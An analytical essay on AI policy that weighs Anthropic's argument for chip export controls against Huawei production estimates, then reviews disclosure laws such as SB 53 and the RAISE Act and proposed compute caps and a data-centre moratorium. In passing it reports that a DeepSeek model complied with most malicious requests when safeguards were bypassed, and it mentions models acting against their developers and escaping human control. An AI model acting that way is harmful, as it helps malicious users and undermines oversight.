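In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic says that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It attributes these figures to an analysis of the two companies' product roadmaps. That analysis is almost certainly Chris McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which makes the same comparison and gets the same percentages.

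McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company would make by each chip's processing performance. Anthropic quoted the figures least favourable to its case, 4% and 2%, which come from his more generous scenario for Huawei. In that scenario Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice what he considered likely. He assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million and then 10.1 million, and that each new generation would account for 20% of its output in the first year and 80% in the second. With his median assumptions, Huawei's share is under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027.

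His percentages compare Huawei with one American company, so they leave out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, as well as Google's and Amazon's own chips. They count a year's production rather than all installed chips, and exclude chips that China smuggles, rents or imports under licence. A figure of 4% for Huawei's output therefore does not mean that Chinese developers have 4% of the computing power of American developers.

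Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, made a separate estimate in 2026 based on how much memory Huawei could obtain. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Chinese companies had accumulated over ten million foreign stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Its median estimate for that year is 1.5 million Huawei chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. Half of the Huawei chips use slower memory, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

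| Estimate | What it compares | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, generous to Huawei | Huawei with Nvidia | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | Huawei with Nvidia | Under 4%; 6% at the extreme | None given |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Huawei with Nvidia | Under 1% | About 1% in 2028 |
| IFP | Huawei with all US production | 1–2% | None given |

David Feith cited the IFP estimate in the last row in his June 2026 congressional testimony, which the Hudson Institute published. The estimates are not fully independent, since McGuire and Epoch both rely on Huawei's announced plans, but they estimate Chinese production in different ways and arrive at similar figures.

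Huawei also has trouble improving each chip. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, China would produce 18 times as much memory for AI chips as in late 2026, and Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

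Nvidia and others who want to sell to China object that the controls speed up the growth of the Chinese chip industry, which they are supposed to slow. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gains revenue and experience. According to McGuire, the Trump administration made its H200 decision partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. IFP sets out the commercial version of the argument, that sales of American chips would deny Huawei its home market and slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

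Epoch's account of Huawei's software shows how export controls could help Huawei improve it. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies push it to its limits and report what breaks. Controls send more Chinese work to Huawei's chips, so Huawei gets the same kind of reports. The effect is still small. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and it went back to Nvidia.

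Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chipmaking before the controls existed, for example through its Made in China 2025 plan. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) adds that Beijing would reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever Washington did. As long as Huawei cannot meet demand, American chips add to China's supply and don't displace Huawei's. Beijing's restrictions on H20 and H200 imports are consistent with this reply, since they protected Huawei when American chips were available. But they are also hard to reconcile with a desperate shortage. McGuire explains the H20 restrictions as an attempt to bargain for better chips.

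The objection gets stronger over longer periods. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little historical or current evidence that export controls maintain a performance gap for long. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and that strict enforcement could delay its independence until the late 2030s. The project agrees that China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances in AI come only in the 2030s. Anthropic expects them by 2028, and its case for controls depends heavily on that date.

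### Eleven times the compute and a lead of up to two years

Anthropic's other two figures are less well supported. It says that if the United States tightens its restrictions, it will have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The paper credits "one study" without naming it in the text, so it is unclear whether the figure covers new or installed chips, or what assumptions about smuggling and rented data centres it is based on.

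IFP calculated in December 2025 that if China received no exports and smuggled nothing, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. The range depends on how much developers use a faster, less precise number format that Nvidia's newer chips support. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The figure of 11 falls between these cases, as one might expect from tight controls with some leakage.

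Anthropic says it "may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the United States and its allies act against both evasion and distillation, but it shows no calculation. For a crude estimate, suppose Chinese developers have one-eleventh of the American compute and learn every efficiency trick at the same time as their rivals. If their stock of chips stayed the same while efficiency improved fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, they would need about 21 months to match what American developers can do today. If they also expanded their compute 4.2-fold a year, the growth rate McGuire gives for frontier training runs since 2018, they would need about 10 months.

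So an 11-fold advantage could produce a lead within Anthropic's range, but a two-year lead would require nearly freezing China's supply of chips. Returns also diminish, since doubling the American advantage adds only three to six months on the same assumptions. Distillation or theft would shorten the lead. Anthropic believes the lead will lengthen as models do more AI research, because the country with more compute will also improve its algorithms faster. If that effect is strong, the crude calculation understates the lead.

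### The danger of an authoritarian lead

Anthropic fears that powerful AI could remove a limit on repression. Dictatorships have always needed people to carry out surveillance and make arrests, and those people can refuse or be too few. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. It also expects powerful AI to bring a military advantage, because a government could deploy a model's new abilities "in weeks, not years".

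Anthropic's most concrete example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities and links them into working attacks. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs with it in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it against American infrastructure.

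Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes much of this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. His main objection, based on his study of more than ten general-purpose technologies, is that they take a long time to change economies and armies. Electricity transformed militaries over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He also doubts that China would put equally good models to use faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. And he thinks it is a big leap to conclude that authoritarian repression would take hold around the world if China kept pace in AI.

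Ding concedes that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development, though he expects organisations to adapt slowly even then. He partly accepts the Mythos example, because Chinese rules may require companies to report software vulnerabilities to the government. His charge that Anthropic keeps postponing the arrival of transformative AI is less convincing. Amodei predicted 2026 or 2027, and the company now expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with his prediction.

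According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical products than about a race to human-level AI. Denying China chips does less to hold it back in those areas. Anthropic similarly warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply abroad. The danger Anthropic describes may therefore depend less on who has the best model than on how widely a government uses a good one.

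### Does a lead make caution easier?

Anthropic argues that when rivals' AI systems are close in capability, companies rush releases and skip safety work, and governments hesitate to regulate. It says a comfortable American lead would relieve that pressure and give Washington more influence in talks with Beijing. The company also says that Chinese laboratories are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

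Those figures are a reason to want careful developers in front, but they don't show that developers become more careful when they have a lead. Ding cites a formal model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues. In the version where each team knows only its own progress, extra competitors make things worse when capability is low and better when it is high. The model can't settle the matter, but it shows that Anthropic's assumption isn't obvious. Caution also shortens the lead. A company that is twelve months ahead and uses six of them for testing is only six months ahead when it finishes.

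Critics also argue that talk of a race helps to create one. At the hearing where Mahmood gave his seven-month estimate, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, said that whoever fields the best models on the best infrastructure would probably win "the 21st century". Chinese officials who take such statements seriously have a strong reason to speed up. Anthropic avoids some of this language. In its paper, it rejects the description of AI as a race with a finish line, and Amodei wrote in 2025 that he did not regard DeepSeek's staff as adversaries and wanted everyone to share the benefits of AI. But Anthropic also calls for a "commanding lead" in the paper, which it published while President Trump was visiting China.

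The reply that Beijing was already competing is correct, since China's industrial plans predate the controls. American rhetoric therefore can't be the original cause of the competition, but it could still make agreement harder. Ding expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation, especially if checks on the chips themselves turn out to be a useful way of verifying an agreement. Anthropic holds that talks go best when the United States is far ahead, but it offers no example of a large technological lead that produced such an agreement.

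### Where the evidence is strongest and weakest

The claim that China cannot soon replace American chips has the best support. Several estimates agree, and they would have to be very wrong for Huawei's output to come close to Nvidia's this decade. The evidence that controls restrict China's compute is nearly as strong for chip factories and purchases of millions of chips, but weaker for the tens of thousands that a single laboratory needs to stay close to the frontier. The link between compute and capability is well established in general, but the large American advantage in chips has so far coincided with a capability lead of only several months.

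An authoritarian lead in AI poses a credible risk of worse repression, which China already practises with weaker tools. A sudden military advantage is much less certain. The weakest claim is that a large lead over China makes caution and negotiation easier. It rests almost entirely on reasoning about incentives, and a company could use the same lead to sell more models.

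## What Anthropic asked for at home in 2025

Chip export controls were one of six subjects Anthropic listed in its summary of its March 2025 submission to the White House. The others were national security testing, the security of AI laboratories, energy, government use of AI, and economic effects. None of the domestic requests would have limited what an American company could train. In July the company also proposed that large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it supported state laws of that kind.

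### Electricity, permits and federal customers

Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 because it expected a single training cluster to draw five gigawatts by then. An H100 draws up to about 0.7 kilowatts, and 1.5 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable assumption once its share of the server, network and cooling is included. At that rate, five gigawatts would run about 3.3 million H100s, which would cost about $78 billion at the price Anthropic uses. Newer chips draw more power and do more work with it, so a real cluster would contain fewer chips.

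That is nearly 2,000 times the size of a 1,700-H100 purchase, which Anthropic considered too large for a middle-tier country to make without review, and almost four times the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 production. Fifty gigawatts would supply ten such clusters, though Anthropic also wanted power for running finished models.

To increase the power supply, Anthropic asked federal agencies to set and enforce permit deadlines, approve transmission lines faster, and work with states and towns to reduce state and local requirements. It also suggested building power plants next to data centres on federal land and redirecting some existing federal funds to energy projects. Without enough power, it argued, American developers might have to move abroad, where a foreign government could pressure them or steal their model weights. Some authoritarian governments were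 already offering cheap energy. On this argument, an electricity shortage at home undermines export controls by pushing chips and models out of the country.

The submission also asked the administration to find every case where federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to that work where appropriate. Anthropic expected this to effectively give every government worker an AI assistant. Its examples included tax processing and the backlogs at the Social Security Administration. It also wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to use all their existing powers to buy AI faster. Anthropic sells AI assistants, so the request would have enlarged its own market.

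### Testing, if there is evidence

On oversight, Anthropic first wanted the government to get better at testing models. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, a body in the Commerce Department that tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. Under Anthropic's proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies and the companies. The testers would need classified computing facilities and specialised staff. The administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Anthropic praised the July Action Plan for affirming the center's work.

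Anthropic accepted that the government should require developers to test their models "if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks". The government would therefore build its capacity to test, use it to gather evidence, and only then decide whether to require testing. Anthropic did not say how serious a risk had to be to count as critical, or who would judge the evidence.

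In the submission, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, had improved at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development, and called this concerning. It had also found that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious, though Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a direct threat. Despite these findings, Anthropic did not ask for compulsory testing in March 2025.

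### The July 2025 disclosure framework

Anthropic ended the submission by saying, in general terms, that it wanted companies to share more about how they develop and test models. On 7 July 2025, it turned this into a two-page proposal, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. The duties would apply to companies above a combination of thresholds for compute, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. The accompanying post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), gave two possible cutoffs, $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, but no figure for compute.

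Each covered company would have to write a "Secure Development Framework" before releasing a model. The framework would explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defined as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and serious harm from models acting on their own against the intentions of their developers and users. It would also name a responsible executive and describe how employees could raise concerns. The company would publish the framework and certify that it was following it. With each new model, it would also publish a system card reporting the tests it ran, their results and the safeguards it added. It could leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety if it briefly said what it had omitted and why.

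Each company would write the rules that it then had to follow. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and another promises only that a committee will discuss such a model. The first developer would break the law by releasing the model, while the second could release it once the committee had discussed it. Outsiders could at least see that the second promise was weaker and press that developer to improve it.

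Anthropic's proposal would forbid intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance and let an attorney general seek civil penalties for material violations. The proposal did not specify a penalty amount. Companies would have 30 days to correct a violation.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California was the first state to turn this approach into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, three weeks after Anthropic endorsed it, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller companies that train frontier models must publish a basic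 report with each release and report serious incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer can weaken its commitments, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

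SB 53 was stricter than Anthropic's July proposal because it required incident reports and summaries of internal risks, which the proposal did not. But SB 53's revenue threshold was looser, at five times the figure Anthropic had suggested.

Legislators had weakened the bill before it passed. An earlier version required outside audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Amendments listed by the California Legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internally used models confidential.

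In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) asked for developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards and for regulators to have the power to update the rules, but it did not ask for the audits to be restored. It also warned that a threshold based only on training compute might miss some powerful models.

Anthropic's support for New York's RAISE Act is less straightforward. The state legislature passed the bill in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, it would have forbidden a developer to release a model that the developer itself judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. That went beyond disclosure. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* called the bill potentially the most significant state AI law in the country.

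Clark had "some concerns" about the bill, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. He thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill put smaller companies at real risk. Some safety advocates angrily accused Anthropic of misrepresenting the bill.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after the legislature agreed to change it. Her objection resembled Clark's. She wrote that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendments define large developers by California's revenue threshold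 instead of by compute. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* no longer contains the ban on releasing dangerous models.

| | Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No figure | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
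| Company size | $100 million revenue, or $1 billion research or capital spending (examples) | Over $500 million revenue for the main duties | Over $500 million revenue for the main duties |
| Incident reports | Not included | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | No figure | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

Amodei has since named RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. His claim is hard to reconcile with Clark's comments on the June bill, but it is more plausible for the final version, which is close to the California law that Anthropic had already endorsed.

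### The proposed ban on state laws

While New York was debating RAISE, the US Senate was considering a provision that would have stopped all states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*. As The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports, he called it "far too blunt an instrument" and objected that it would prevent states from acting while offering no national plan. He sympathised with its aim of avoiding inconsistent state laws. The Senate dropped the provision in July.

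Later that month Anthropic said it would ideally like a single national disclosure standard, and that it opposed blocking state laws "if the federal government fails to act". Congress could therefore have replaced the state laws with a national disclosure law without contradicting Anthropic's position. When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic again asked for a federal version.

### Why disclosure came first

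Anthropic's preference for disclosure goes back to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts to produce a policy framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

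In a public letter in July 2024, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It wanted the bill to drop pre-harm enforcement and instead hold developers liable if inadequate precautions led to a catastrophe. Legislators made some of the changes, and in a second public letter in August, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

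A year later, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it was more critical of SB 1047, objecting to the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates." Amodei told reporters that he had seen a good idea in SB 1047 but had worried that its precise tests would soon be out of date, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

Amodei gave the fullest explanation in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or escape human control, but not what form those dangers would take or how best to test for them. He argues that a law written then would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. Disclosure would let the public and scientists watch the risks develop, and legislators could then write narrow rules for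 the ones that proved real.

He supports this with the company's experience of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety rules it has followed since 2023. When Anthropic fixed a list of requirements in advance, unimportant ones could take up "95%" of its compliance work while major risks were missing from the list. The figure looks like an illustration, since he gives no data for it. He adds that a law is much harder to change than a company's own policy, which can be corrected quickly.

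The definition of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's July 2025 proposal did not mention cyberattacks. Claude Mythos Preview appeared nine months later, and its hacking abilities became Amodei's main evidence that AI needed stricter rules. SB 53 covers cyberattacks, but only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model's attack on a power grid may fall outside that definition if a criminal closely directs it. A company can still fill this gap itself, as Anthropic did by including cyber offence in the framework it published under SB 53.

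But legislators can set a general duty in law and let an agency revise the technical details. Anthropic requested roughly this when it asked for regulators with the power to update SB 53. The difficulty of predicting risks is therefore a good reason to keep a detailed list of tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no compulsory tests at all.

Waiting for evidence is also risky, as Amodei recognises. He mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Disclosure makes the effects visible sooner, but it helps only if legislators can act before the harm occurs. In the same essay he says that Congress can take several years to act and that policymakers' early steps are at least a year behind AI's progress. New York's disclosure law will take effect after Anthropic has asked for something stronger.

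The essay gives a second reason for starting with disclosure. Amodei says measures such as disclosure laws and export controls "felt like all that was possible" while most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology. Both reasons can be true, but the second would have led to the same choice even if Anthropic had known exactly which tests to require.

### Is "light-touch" a fair description?

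Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) called disclosure a light-touch way to approach policy. Anthropic similarly said that any regulation should stay "lightweight and flexible".

Disclosure is lighter than licensing, which lets BIS stop a chip sale before it happens. Under SB 53, a developer can publish its report on the day it releases a model, and no official has to approve the report or the model. The amended RAISE Act is closer to licensing in form, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so filing it registers the developer without any review of the model.

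The Diffusion Rule required permission to export the weights of a model above a threshold of 10^26 training operations, while California uses the same threshold to trigger a duty to publish. One of the five-gigawatt clusters that Anthropic expected by 2027 would pass that threshold in less than a day at 40% of its peak speed.

Under strict liability, developers could release what they liked but would have to pay for the harm their models caused, however careful they had been. If a model contributed to an accident that did $1 billion of damage, a strictly liable developer could owe the whole sum. Under SB 53, a developer that had followed its framework would owe nothing if it reported the accident on time, and at most $1 million if it didn't. Victims could still sue under ordinary law, but they would generally have to show that the developer had been careless. Anthropic had proposed liability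 of roughly that kind for catastrophes in its 2024 letter, but did not mention it in its 2025 proposal.

The description is fair about restrictions and penalties, but it understates SB 53's effect on safety policies. Before the law, a developer could abandon its policy without telling anyone, and now it can be sued for breaking its own published rules. This change matters most for companies that would otherwise have published little. Anthropic already published a safety policy and system cards, and it described the law as making standard practice compulsory.

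This is one basis for the charge of regulatory capture, in which a company uses regulation to hold back its competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing this strategy by spreading fear, and blamed it for state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a similar accusation in November after Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by Claude.

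The charge that Anthropic wanted to stifle competition fits the disclosure laws poorly. A startup with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from the main duties, and Clark had criticised RAISE partly for the risk to smaller companies. Amodei told reporters that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it. Much of the technology industry opposed the bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association called for a veto of RAISE, and a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reportedly planned to spend at least six figures against it and similar bills. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised the "legislative restraint" of SB 53, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. Anthropic may still gain an advantage over large rivals that disclose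 less, but publishing a safety framework is a small burden for a company of that size.

A stronger criticism is that these rules were too weak. They depend on companies' accounts of their own tests, and California dropped the audits that would have checked those accounts. A developer can comply fully, publish an alarming test result and release the model the same day. Amodei said in 2025 that SB 53 could have gone further. In 2026 he wrote that disclosure laws and export controls were "not enough", and Anthropic proposed letting the government block dangerous models.

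## Domestic compute caps and the case for them

The disclosure rules that Anthropic supported in 2025 put no limit on the size of a model. Some safety advocates want the government to impose a domestic cap. Depending on the proposal, it would limit the computation used to train one model, the size or speed of a cluster of chips, total computing power, or the construction of data centres.

The idea drew wide attention in 2023. That March, more than 1,000 technology executives and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed a letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed treaty text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Its drafters drew on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and found few earlier attempts to write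 concrete text for such an agreement.

### Ceilings on a single training run

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, proposes a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would count all the computation behind a model's output, including fine-tuning and data preparation. A distilled model's total would include the computation that went into the model it copied, so a developer could not get around the ceiling by using distillation. Companies would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP.

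Aguirre would enforce the ceiling largely through the chips themselves. Each chip would have a secret cryptographic key for signing messages. To keep working, it would need regular permission from a "governor", by default the company that sold it. If the governor licenses only a little computation at a time, it can stop a training run by withholding the next licence. Signed messages also show roughly where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away.

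Each country where developers train or run models would write the ceiling into its own law. In Aguirre's example, the United States goes first. It asks companies that are based there, do business there or use American-made chips to stop any runs above the ceiling, and it can lift the pause if other countries refuse to follow. Aguirre also wants an international agreement that includes China, because the ceiling is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at every kind of thinking.

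*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a ceiling a thousand times lower. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt superintelligence development until someone can show how to build it safely. Their draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, because many of those models' weights have been published and nobody can recall them. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. They would check the code against a list of permitted techniques, and either country's inspectors could refuse.

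The MIRI plan needs a treaty to work. The United States and China would run it together, each with a veto. The plan relies on inspectors partly because its authors are less confident than Aguirre about chip locks. Aguirre thinks today's chips already have the hardware for a first version of these locks, while the MIRI authors expect it to take another two to five years to develop locks that can resist a capable government.

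Aguirre can set a higher cap because he doesn't rely on it alone. Below the cap, he would make developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems liable for any harm, and would eventually require licences. The MIRI authors chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they wanted to leave a margin in case algorithms improve.

### Limits on clusters and on total compute

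The MIRI draft would also require anyone whose chips together exceed the speed or memory of 16 H100s to keep them in a declared, monitored site. Larger clusters would remain legal at such sites, but the threshold would act as a cap everywhere else. Governments would have 120 days to find and gather the chips. Inspectors could then use cameras and power readings, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it matched. They could also require slow cables between chips. Training a large model needs much faster connections than running a finished one, so a site with slow cables could serve users without being able to train. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

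Aguirre's second limit would bar any AI system from running faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. A system running at that rate would perform 10^27 operations in 116 days.

Proposals to limit a country's total compute are much less developed. The Diffusion Rule set such limits, but only for foreign countries. Under the MIRI draft, the council that runs the treaty could limit how many AI chips its members make each year. The draft doesn't specify a number or how it would be divided among countries. The limit would let members replace old chips and expand modestly, while preventing a country from stockpiling enough chips to leave the treaty and quickly build something dangerous. Because chips last only a few years, limiting production eventually limits the number in use as well. If chips lasted four years and members made a million a year, about four million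 would eventually be in use.

### The data-centre moratorium

The proposal closest to becoming American law would stop construction of AI data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on 24 June.

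The Senate text would bar anyone from starting, continuing or upgrading an AI data centre. The definition covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale". It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100, 20 megawatts is enough for about 13,000 chips, which could perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

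Existing data centres could keep operating, and the bill doesn't limit what they train. A company could still do a record-breaking training run by taking longer. But since the definition includes server racks, replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count as an upgrade. So although the bill doesn't set a figure for the country's total computing power, it comes close to freezing it.

The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. One condition is that the government must approve AI products before their release, so the moratorium is partly meant to make Congress give the government a way to block releases. Other conditions concern workers' share of the gains from AI, electricity bills, the environment, union jobs and the right of local communities to reject a data centre. The Energy Department could inspect sites, issue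 subpoenas and withhold future permits, but the bill specifies no fines.

The bill binds only the United States, but its export clause would require the Commerce Department to stop shipments of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Such a ban could hit allies like Japan as well as China, so it goes much further than Anthropic's own requests on chips. The bill's findings quote Amodei in support, including a 2026 remark that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries did too, although the bill does not make its domestic limits depend on other countries acting.

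In March, most lawmakers in both parties rejected the proposed moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said it amounted to waving a "surrender flag" to China, and the Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned of slower online services and hundreds of thousands of lost jobs.

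The bill's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress after campaigns in which data centres were a major issue. The Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for the bill's passage on 17 November. The group included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress in January, and President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could veto it. Supporters also have different reasons for backing it. Representative Chellie Pingree spoke about energy prices, the power grid and pollution. Cheaper electricity would address some of those concerns but wouldn't make AI models safer.

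### What the ceilings mean in chips

The ceilings are easier to compare as numbers of chips. The table assumes, as before, that an H100 achieves 40% of its peak speed and that a training run lasts 90 days.

| FLOP | Where the number comes from | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: approval required above this | 3 | $75,000 |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft: ceiling on further training of existing models | 32 | $750,000 |
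| 10^24 | MIRI draft: ceiling on new models | 320 | $7.5 million |
| 5 × 10^24 | Diffusion Rule: output of the largest licence-free order | 1,700 | $40 million |
| 10^26 | SB 53 and RAISE: disclosure duties begin | 32,000 | $750 million |
| 10^27 | Aguirre: ceiling on any model | 320,000 | $7.5 billion |

A buyer could have exceeded the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 17 days with the 1,700 chips in a licence-free order. In 90 days, those chips could do about as much computation as it took to train DeepSeek's R1 (roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24). Both figures come from Scher and colleagues, who count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. Their ceiling would therefore have forbidden models that companies had already released. A ceiling of 10^26 would have allowed a training run 25 times as large as R1's.

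Few developers publish their training compute, which makes it harder to tell whether the leading American models of late 2026 exceed Aguirre's ceiling. The ceiling was higher than the compute used to train any model by March 2025. At McGuire's growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, frontier runs would be about 12 times as large by December 2026 as they were then. If the largest run in March 2025 used more than about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, a run on this trend would now exceed the ceiling.

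Either ceiling would conflict with what Anthropic expected to build. One of its projected five-gigawatt clusters, filled with H100s, would reach the 10^27 FLOP ceiling in about nine days and the MIRI ceiling in about 13 minutes. Companies could still use such a cluster to run finished models or train many small ones, but they would have little reason to build it for a single training run.

### The argument for a ceiling

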